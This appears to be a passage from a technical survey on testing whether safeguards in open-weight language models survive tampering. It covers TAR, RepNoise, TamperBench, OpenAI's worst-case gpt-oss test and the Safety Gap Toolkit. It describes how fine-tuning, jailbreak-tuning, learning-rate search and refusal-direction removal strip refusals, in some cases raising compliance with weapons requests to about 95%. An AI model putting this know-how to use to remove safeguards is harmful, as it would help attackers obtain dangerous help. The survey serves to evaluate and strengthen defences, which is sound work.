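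The developers also showed that a user could adapt the protected model to a harmless purpose. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used a learning rate ten times lower than in the main attacks, so this is evidence only about gentle fine-tuning. However, when TAR kept hazardous accuracy low during an attack, it usually did so by ruining the model's general ability too, so an ordinary user whose data included some of the forgotten material could end up with a broken model.

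Much of TAR's resistance depends on training against similar attacks. Two of the 26 test attacks combined retain-set and forget-set data in one run. This kind of attack raised accuracy to 58.7% when the developers left it out of the training simulations, but only to 29.7% when they included it. Including it also lowered the average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but a low average partly reflects how many of the test attacks they anticipated.

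RepNoise did less well when other researchers tested it. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests of refusal training, five fine-tuning attacks on RepNoise raised the share of successful harmful requests from 18.8% to an average of 74.5%. Those attacks used data from a different source, so they too were outside the in-distribution claim. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes several limitations of RepNoise and suggests that similar defences may share the same limits against adaptive attacks.

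### An order for the checks

The order in which a tester makes these changes affects what a failure means. If the developers' own attack breaks the safeguard when run with a new seed, they can't object that the attack was unfair. A tester who starts with an unusual attack may only confirm a weakness the developers never denied.

1. **Reproduce the reported number.** Use the developers' model, code, data and settings, including any fixed seed. Qi and colleagues could replicate RepNoise's results once they removed the randomness, which showed that their set-up was sound. If the number doesn't come out, ask the developers before going further, as Qi and colleagues did with both teams. Read the attack code for faults in the loss and for overlap between training and test data. Then, still without attacking, try other prompt formats and tests that require written answers.

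2. **Vary only the seed.** Run each attack at least five times, confirm that the order of the data really changes, and report the worst result alongside the average. Do the same with the undefended model, so that readers can see how much of its ability has returned.

3. **Vary the settings within the claimed threat model.** Replace the developers' training code with a well-tested implementation. Then search over learning rates, schedules, datasets, and full and low-rank fine-tuning, as far as the claim allows. Study where the defence gets its effect, because that can point to the setting most likely to break it. Record the compute, so that nobody can attribute a success to a larger budget. If the safeguard fails for some settings, the developers should narrow the claim to the ones it survives.

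4. **Go beyond the threat model.** For both of these defences, that means pruning and other direct edits to the weights, such as the removal of a refusal direction that Kuo and colleagues tried on TAR. For RepNoise, it also means data unlike the data used to build it. Report these results separately from the test of the developers' claim.

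## Comparing defences on equal terms

Published results rarely show a developer which of several defences holds up best, because each team tests its own defence in its own way. Hossain and colleagues looked for three common safety tests in the papers behind four well-known defences and found that none of the tests appeared in more than one paper. O'Brien and colleagues tried to compare the fine-tuning attacks in earlier work and found that the models, data, text length, batch size and other settings all varied. They could tabulate how many training steps each team ran, but not how many each attack needed.

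Two comparisons gave very different results for TAR. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a model protected with TAR was less harmful under attack than the undefended model. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), TAR did far worse than ordinary safety fine-tuning. Both results may be correct, since the studies used different base models, attack data and scores.

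### What has to match

All the defences should be applied to the same model. Small models tend to look safer after an attack because their harmful answers are of lower quality, so a defence can seem stronger on a small model than on a large one. Hossain and colleagues found that the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT under malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, although the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. The choice between a base and a chat version also matters. Qwen3 chat models were usually less harmful after attacks than the base versions, while the order was reversed for Llama 3.

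Defences should also use the same training data, because the data changes the model whatever the method. CTRL, one of the defences Hossain and colleagues re-implemented, rewrites training data into more predictable text. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from above 0.4 to 0.08. But when they trained the model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, it scored 0.03. The damage therefore came from the data or the training settings, not from the rewriting.

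The attacker's data can matter just as much. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long fine-tuning attack, records the total change in the weights, and trains the model to stay safe when that change is added. The table shows the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

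| Attack data | Ordinary safety fine-tuning (%) | TAR (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that PATCHER reduces attack success by 67.5% compared with the second-best method. That figure matches the first row, where the second-best method is ordinary safety fine-tuning. In the last row, the reduction compared with safety fine-tuning is only 6%.

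The attacker's search effort, the model's general ability after the defence and the measures have to match too, and these are harder to equalise.

### Why one attack setting misleads

Some defences mainly change which learning rate works best for the attacker. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, each training step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $|1 - \eta\lambda|$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the curvature (see "Setting the attacker's budget"). With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the distance halves at every step. If a defence makes the bowl ten times steeper, the factor becomes $|1 - 5| = 4$, so the same attack moves away from the bottom and fails. But lowering the learning rate to 0.05 brings the factor back to 0.5. If a defence makes the bowl ten times flatter instead, the original attack still has about 60% of the distance left after ten steps, and raising the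 learning rate to 5 restores the original speed. In both cases, the attacker only has to search for a new learning rate.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, for example, reports relearning attacks on models protected with ten earlier defences, using up to five learning rates and three random seeds. Its table gives the average number of steps before accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60%, or the final accuracy if an attack did not pass 60% within about 510 steps.

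| Defence | Accuracy before attack (%) | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR looks almost unbroken because the attack gains less than two points. At the higher rates, the attack passes 60% within about 130 steps on average. If the attacker uses the best rate for each model, TAR takes 66 steps to break, compared with 20 for ELM and 10 for the undefended model. TAR therefore delays the attacker, but by much less than the first column of results suggests.

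The undefended model also needed some training to pass 60%, so these step counts include learning as well as recovery. A filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, included in the same comparison, took 126 steps at the highest rate. It was pretrained differently from the Llama models, and even its unfiltered counterpart learned effectively only at rates of $10^{-5}$ and above, so the fair comparison is with the counterpart's result, not TAR's.

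A fair comparison requires a new search for the best attack settings on every protected model, with the same number of trials each time. Reusing the settings that worked best on the undefended model favours any defence that changes which settings work best.

### Tuning the defences as well

A defence can also do badly because the tester chose poor settings for it, and the settings in the original papers don't always transfer. Hossain and colleagues found that SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, had little effect at its published learning rate, so they raised the rate 40-fold. They cut CTRL's training from 50 passes to 5 because 50 made the model forget too much. For RSN-Tune, which retrains only the units that seem to matter for safety, they found no evidence of protection against harmless fine-tuning, even when they ran the developers' own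 code.

Testers may run different versions of a defence under the same name. The original TAR simulates an attack of 64 steps in each round of training, while a version in another team's code simulates a single step with a different optimiser. Results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the other.

Tuning a defence can also reduce the damage it does to the model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and the single-step TAR against a weakened attack (see "Setting the attacker's budget"). In five of six cases, the tuned version did less damage than the default one. The default Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, and the tuned version lowered it by 8.

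Each defence should be tuned with equal effort, though this is hard in practice. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six defences on four models. It chose the settings of four defences with a validation score that combined harmfulness and general ability, but used the final checkpoint for Booster and CTRAP. A low rank for either could therefore reflect less tuning. The imbalance may be greater in a paper that introduces a new defence, because the developers know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it.

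Testers should also use different attacks for tuning and for the final comparison. Otherwise, the comparison will favour the defence that was best fitted to the test.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench*, which Hossain and colleagues published at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, is the broadest comparison on common terms. Its main experiment covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five are protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested using weights released by the defences' developers.

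The benchmark runs nine attacks on each model:

- Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, one fully and one with low-rank adaptation. They represent accidental damage.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful requests and answers: fully, with low-rank adaptation, and in French translation.
- Three use *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests that come with a particular framing or trigger.
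- One leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model.

Each fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples and at most 1,024 steps. Hossain and colleagues run an automated search of 40 trials for every pair of model and attack, varying the learning rate, number of steps and prompt layout. They discard any trial that lowers the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its pre-attack value, and report the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The eight fine-tuning attacks alone required 6,720 trials.

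The attack on prompt vectors did not include a search, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. It did comparatively little harm to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it might have done more with the same search effort as the other attacks.

All 21 models reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful answers scored almost as high, at 0.82 for full and 0.81 for low-rank training, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

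The table compares the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two protected versions of it. CRL, or contrastive representation learning, pushes the model's activations on different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't answer them in detail. The last column gives the average refusal rate after the malicious attacks.

| Version | MMLU-Pro before attack | Worst-case StrongREJECT | Refusals after attack (%) |
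|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.88 | 10 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 | 9–13 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 | 38 |

The other three versions used representation rerouting; ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training; and LAT, which trains the model while disturbing its activations. After attacks, they too refused only about 9% to 13% of requests. CRL gave some protection against accidental damage. Fine-tuning on harmless text raised the model's average score to 0.26 with CRL and to 0.35 without it.

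An earlier abstract for the benchmark, by Hossain and colleagues, described CRL, under the name "Triplet", as a leading defence of its kind. The published paper also covers 21 models and nine attacks, but finds almost no difference between CRL and the undefended model under malicious attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and ran the same attacks and searches on the resulting 21 models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD each changed the undefended model's average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

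The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing on questions with up to ten options. Attacks still raised the models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. T-Vaccine trains a model to refuse while disturbing the activations in selected layers. Its developers measured general ability only after further training on a useful task, so their tests could have missed this damage.

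Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. With 30 trials per attack, low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Jailbreak-tuning raised their scores to 0.88 and 0.89, respectively. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also scored higher than its smaller version, as noted earlier.

These experiments tested whether models still refuse, not whether they still hold hazardous knowledge. The information requested in StrongREJECT's prompts can be found on the internet, so a model with no specialist knowledge of biological weapons could still get a high score. The results therefore don't show whether unlearning or data filtering works. Hossain and colleagues state this limitation and also note their limited coverage of models above 8 billion parameters.

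### Which model sets the limit on lost ability?

TAR has the lowest worst-case score in the table above, but its MMLU-Pro score was only 0.18 before any attack. Its apparent strength depends on which model's ability the tester uses for the 10% limit.

Hossain and colleagues use the protected model's own score before the attack. An attack on TAR then counts if the resulting model scores at least

$$0.9 \times 0.18 = 0.162$$

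If the limit refers to the undefended model instead, the attacked model must score at least

$$0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.405$$

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on TAR, with these invented results:

| Attack | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro | Counts with the limit at 0.162 | Counts with the limit at 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.17 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.45 | 0.41 | Yes | Yes |

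TAR's worst-case score is 0.76 with the lower limit and 0.45 with the higher one. Its advantage over the undefended model, which reached 0.88, therefore grows from 0.12 to 0.43 although the model is the same. The choice of limit makes no difference to CRL, because it started at 0.45, the same as the undefended model, and so its limit is 0.405 either way.

Raising the limit can only remove attacks from the count, so it can only make a defence look safer. Only defences that damaged the model benefit. If none of the attacks on TAR had brought its MMLU-Pro score up to 0.405, no attack would have counted, and TAR would have seemed perfectly safe because it had damaged the model.

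The lower limit has the opposite fault: it can count an attack as successful even when the resulting model is nearly useless. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the utility constraint, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The constraint rightly excludes that model, but it would accept an attacked TAR model that scored 17% and was no more useful to a criminal.

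The lower limit also leaves little room for measurement error. Hossain and colleagues sampled 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a 10% drop is about ten questions from TAR's own score and about 25 from the undefended model's.

A better solution is to set a minimum for general ability before any attack, for instance 90% of the undefended model's score. TAR would fail that test and CRL would pass. For defences that pass, the two limits can differ by at most 10%, so the choice between them hardly matters. A defence that fails should be compared with an undefended model of similar ability, since a developer willing to publish a model that scores 0.18 could publish a smaller one instead.

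### Choosing the measures

A low multiple-choice score can reflect failure to follow the answer format as well as lost ability. TAR didn't give a letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro answers, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic marker counted those answers as wrong. When another language model judged the full answers, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%, so most of the loss was real. (The paper's main text attributes 8 points of the loss to this problem, but the appendix figures imply 6.) In the other cases that Hossain and colleagues checked, using the judge made no meaningful difference. The automatic marker is adequate for most models, but it is likely to fail on those whose ability is in dispute.

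Scores on different tests of harmfulness correlate only moderately. Hossain and colleagues compared how much each test's score changed for 48 combinations of model and attack. Changes in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes in JailbreakBench scores, 0.66 with SafetyGap, which covers help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which grades answers against companies' usage rules. Even at 0.71, ranks on one test account for only about half of the variation in ranks on the other. If two defences score close together on one test, another test could easily reverse their order.

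A defence's measured benefit can depend on the grader, even on the same test. Under malicious attacks, CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 when a large language model applied the StrongREJECT rubric. With a smaller model trained to imitate that grading, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, so by this measure CRL appears to give modest protection.

Most measures of general ability agree better with one another. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills, did not correlate with changes in MMLU-Pro scores. An attack could therefore preserve biology skills while damaging general ability, or the reverse, so a tester worried about biological weapons should measure biology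 skills directly.

The size of the gap between two models also depends on whether the comparison uses the worst case or the average. Under malicious attacks, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and the base version 0.84, a gap of 0.08. In the worst case, they scored 0.85 and 0.89, a gap of 0.04. The worst case should come first for an open-weight model, because the attacker chooses the attack. The average still gives a rough idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do.

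### Scoring the whole attack run

All these scores describe the model at one point in an attack, so they don't show how long the defence held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine the results from a whole fine-tuning run in one number, the tamper resistance integral. At step $t$, they measure safety $S(t)$ as one minus the accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability $C(t)$ as the average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and add up the products over a run of $T$ steps:

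$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

(Their formula omits the division by $T$, but their published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.)

Because safety and capability are multiplied at each step, a model scores above zero only if it has some of both at the same time. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, but the integral is zero because the model is never safe and capable at once.

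Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on each of four datasets and tested them every 100 steps. TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. They attribute this to a collapse in capability, which averaged 0.144 while safety averaged 0.917. But a safety score of 0.917 means an accuracy of about 8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The TAR model was probably failing to give valid answers, as it did on MMLU-Pro, and the formula counted each failure as safe.

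A model can also have a good total even if its defence fails early in the attack. In this invented example, both models have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the table shows their accuracy on hazardous questions during the attack.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (%) | 25 | 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.402 |
| Model B (%) | 25 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0.396 |

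Model A's product of safety and capability is 0.45 at every test except at step 100, where it is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. Model B's falls to 0.39 and stays there. Model A has the higher integral when the points are joined with straight lines, even though an attacker could stop at step 100 and keep a model that answers 65% of hazardous questions correctly, while model B never answers more than 35% correctly. Such temporary changes are realistic, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models often got worse and then partly recovered during an attack.

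Capable models with no special protection can also score well on the integral. Phi-3-mini, an ordinary small chat model from Microsoft, scored highest, at 0.358. The best protected model, trained with LAT, scored 0.321, and Dahlgren and Muhamed say it outperformed the undefended baseline, which scored 0.316. However, the protected model was based on Llama 3 and the baseline was Llama 3.1. The difference of 0.005 is also much smaller than the 0.022 change in the baseline's score when they halved the batch size. They conclude that rankings are stable across attack settings, but they used the same learning rate throughout.

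Plotting harmfulness and ability separately avoids these problems. Zloczower and colleagues did this using low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples, and tested each model at 21 points over 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates and attacked the undefended version of each model in the same way. In all 72 runs on protected models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

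The curves also show cases that a single number would hide. VAA, a defence that trains against disturbances to the weights, kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended model's general ability was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, so part of its apparent safety may come from being a weaker model. On Qwen3-8B at the highest rate, the VAA-defended model's harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as its general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the final score understates the danger.

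Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one seed, so small differences between their defences may be chance.

### A checklist for comparisons

1. Apply every defence to the same checkpoint of the same model. Attack the undefended checkpoint as well, with the same search.
2. Give every defence the same training data. Include a control that trains on that data without the defence's special method.
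3. State which implementation of each defence the test used. Allow the same number of tuning trials for each, and keep the attacks used for tuning out of the final test.
4. Set a minimum for general ability before the attack. Report any defence that falls below it separately, next to an undefended model of similar ability.
5. Search for the best attack on each protected model from scratch, with the same number of trials. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again.
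6. Use several attack datasets, including some that differ from the data used to build the defences.
7. State which model's score sets the limit on lost ability. If the protected and undefended models differ much, report the results with both limits.
8. Use at least two measures of harm and read a sample of full answers. For a specific danger, such as biological weapons, test the relevant skills directly.
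9. Report the worst case first, then the average, and plot harm and ability over the attack. Repeat the strongest attacks with several seeds, and treat differences smaller than the variation between seeds as ties.

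## Reporting a result and using it in a release decision

A sound test can still mislead if its report claims more than the attacks showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlearning lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 65% to 27%, and that the model then resisted moderate fine-tuning but failed under a larger attack. The testers could write:

> The model is resistant to tampering.

Their evidence supports a longer statement:

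> Full and low-rank fine-tuning on up to 1,000 biology papers, for up to ten passes, did not raise WMDP biology accuracy above 36%. The testers tried 40 settings per attack and ran the best three with five seeds each. They counted only attacked models that kept at least 90% of the original model's MMLU score. With 3,000 papers, the best run reached 55%. The testers did not try pruning, direction removal or changes to the activations.

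The second version says "did not" where a developer might write "cannot". A developer may reasonably claim "cannot" so that other laboratories can try to refute it, but a test report can only describe the attacks that someone ran. The most useful number is the point of failure. The recovered fraction rises from 0.24 with 1,000 papers to 0.74 with 3,000, so a reader worried about an attacker with 3,000 papers can see that the safeguard failed at that number. Without the 3,000-paper result, the reader couldn't tell whether the safeguard fails at 1,100 papers or at a million.

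Testers can start their list of untried attacks from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which names fine-tuning, activation steering, model editing, pruning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), merging with other models, and inserting backdoors. According to the framework, current safeguards typically fail across this range, so an untried attack leaves a gap in the evidence and should not be counted as a pass.

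Reports of a successful attack need equally careful wording. A rise from 27% to 55% on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the model could guide someone through making a weapon, and some of the gain may come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

Most users will look for these results in the model card, the document that developers publish with a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with an entry for the effort needed to bypass the safeguards, but the card's section on quantitative safety evidence is optional. An entry such as "moderate effort" would be as vague as "resistant to tampering", so the entry should give the attacker's budget and the harm reached at that budget.

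### Two questions about the same model

Most of the tests described so far measure how hard a safeguard is to remove. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know how dangerous the model is once the safeguard is gone. Both answers come from the curve $H^{*}(B)$, the most harm an attacker can reach with budget $B$. To measure difficulty, the tester fixes a level of harm $h$ and finds the smallest budget that reaches it:

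$$B_{\text{break}}(h) = \min\{B : H^{*}(B) \ge h\}$$

To measure danger, the tester fixes the largest budget that a credible attacker could have and reads off the harm, $H^{*}(B_{\max})$.

A small model that loses its refusals after ten training steps may be less dangerous than a very capable one that loses them after thousands, because the small model may lack dangerous knowledge while the capable one may give expert help. If the harm without the safeguard is low enough for the developer to accept, the decision to publish doesn't depend on the safeguard. If that harm is too high, the safeguard has to hold against every credible attacker. This means that $B_{\text{break}}(h)$ must be larger than $B_{\max}$, where $h$ is the lowest level of harm the developer won't accept.

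Tests of tamper resistance are easy to confuse with tests of what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. In its best-known test of an open-weight model, OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove the safeguards and measured what the model could do afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mistakenly describes this test as an assessment of tamper resistance.

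### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues objected that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would change that version.

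The researchers' threat model was an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a model of this level from scratch. To estimate what such an attacker might achieve, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good outcomes instead of showing it correct answers.

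They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

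The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 with clever prompts. The table shows how the further-trained gpt-oss did on four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
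|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Significantly better |

On the third test, the released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after the further training the model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released version was therefore the wrong one to measure. The model stayed below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

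Cybersecurity training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. In simulated networks that required chaining many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Retrying helped more than training, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

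### The decision and its limits

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that the decision also weighed threat models and available safeguards.

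On four further biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model level with o3 was therefore below the High threshold, but the study doesn't show by how much.

The training may also have fallen short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might use larger datasets and better tools, and restore those documents. The "worst case" in the title is therefore still a lower bound, though much higher than a test of the released model would give.

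The study also didn't apply the same training to the other open models, which would probably have scored higher with it. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was and understates what attackers could already do with existing models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in comparing each release with existing models. If every new open model scores three points above the previous best, each developer can call the added risk small, but after five releases the best score has risen by 15 points. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. In practice, a developer needs a risk ceiling that doesn't move when a competitor releases a more capable model.

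After further reinforcement learning by OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on three of four internal biology tests and on the cybersecurity tests where o3 had any success. It scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Reporting that gpt-oss is safe even without its safeguards would overstate these results.

### The gap between the model with and without safeguards

Few developers have OpenAI's training infrastructure, but a rougher estimate costs far less. In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that removes a model's safeguards and compares it before and after. They multiply two scores to estimate the model's *effective dangerous capabilities*:

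$$E = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{WMDP accuracy}$$

$$\text{safety gap} = E_{\text{safeguards removed}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

The compliance rate comes from a new set of 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Dombrowski and colleagues applied the software to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. One attack fine-tuned the models on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and another removed the refusal direction from the weights.

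The released Llama models typically complied with under 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy on WMDP biology, because these safeguards had only suppressed answers. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, $E$ would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For the released models, $E$ mostly stayed below 0.05 at every size, so a developer who tested only those would have missed that the danger grew with size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

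Correct guesses raise the product. A model that guessed every answer but complied with 95% of requests would score 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24. If accuracy is rescaled so that chance counts as zero, $E$ doubles from 0.38 to 0.76 between the two Llama sizes, whereas the original formula gives an increase of little more than half.

The two factors were also measured on different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product of the two may overestimate the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP's proxies for them. Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. Removing the refusal direction barely affected accuracy, so an attacker would probably prefer that method. The researchers could not try it on the 405-billion-parameter model because of hardware limits, and none of the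 models they tested had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

For a release decision, the gap alone can mislead. A dangerous model that never refuses anything has a gap of zero, because there is no refusal to remove. Llama-3.3-70B complied unusually often before any attack, which makes its gap smaller without making it safer. $E$ after removal is the number to compare with a limit on harm. The gap shows how much of that danger a test of the released version would miss.

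### Which developers publish these tests

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed what developers disclose. They covered the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. For each organisation, they read the documentation for its most downloaded model family as of October 2025.

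Only OpenAI reported any tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. But an outsider can't rely on an unpublished test when deciding whether a model is safe to build on.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats an estimate that the best safeguards resist only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when other researchers test them. It adds that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

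The estimate, like any bare step count, is more useful as a warning than as a specification. Casper and colleagues contrast it with developers' claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*. With batches of 16, 10,000 examples is only 625 steps, so some of the disagreement may come from the different units. The units can't account for all of it, since TAR's first claim was for 5,000 steps.

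Public information about newer releases shows little sign of change. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, in August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta evaluated it against its own safety framework for open-weight models. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Microsoft told Reuters in January 2026 that its pre-release evaluations consider the risks when people host a model themselves, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). These assessments are relevant, but a framework or risk rating isn't a tampering result, which requires the developer to state which attacks it ran, with what budget, and what the altered model could do.

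### Is it worth raising the attacker's costs?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a safeguard can at most make tampering onerous. They still think such measures are worthwhile because several imperfect ones together can reduce harm. By contrast, the computer scientist Justin Cappos calls bypassed safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' October 2026 article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

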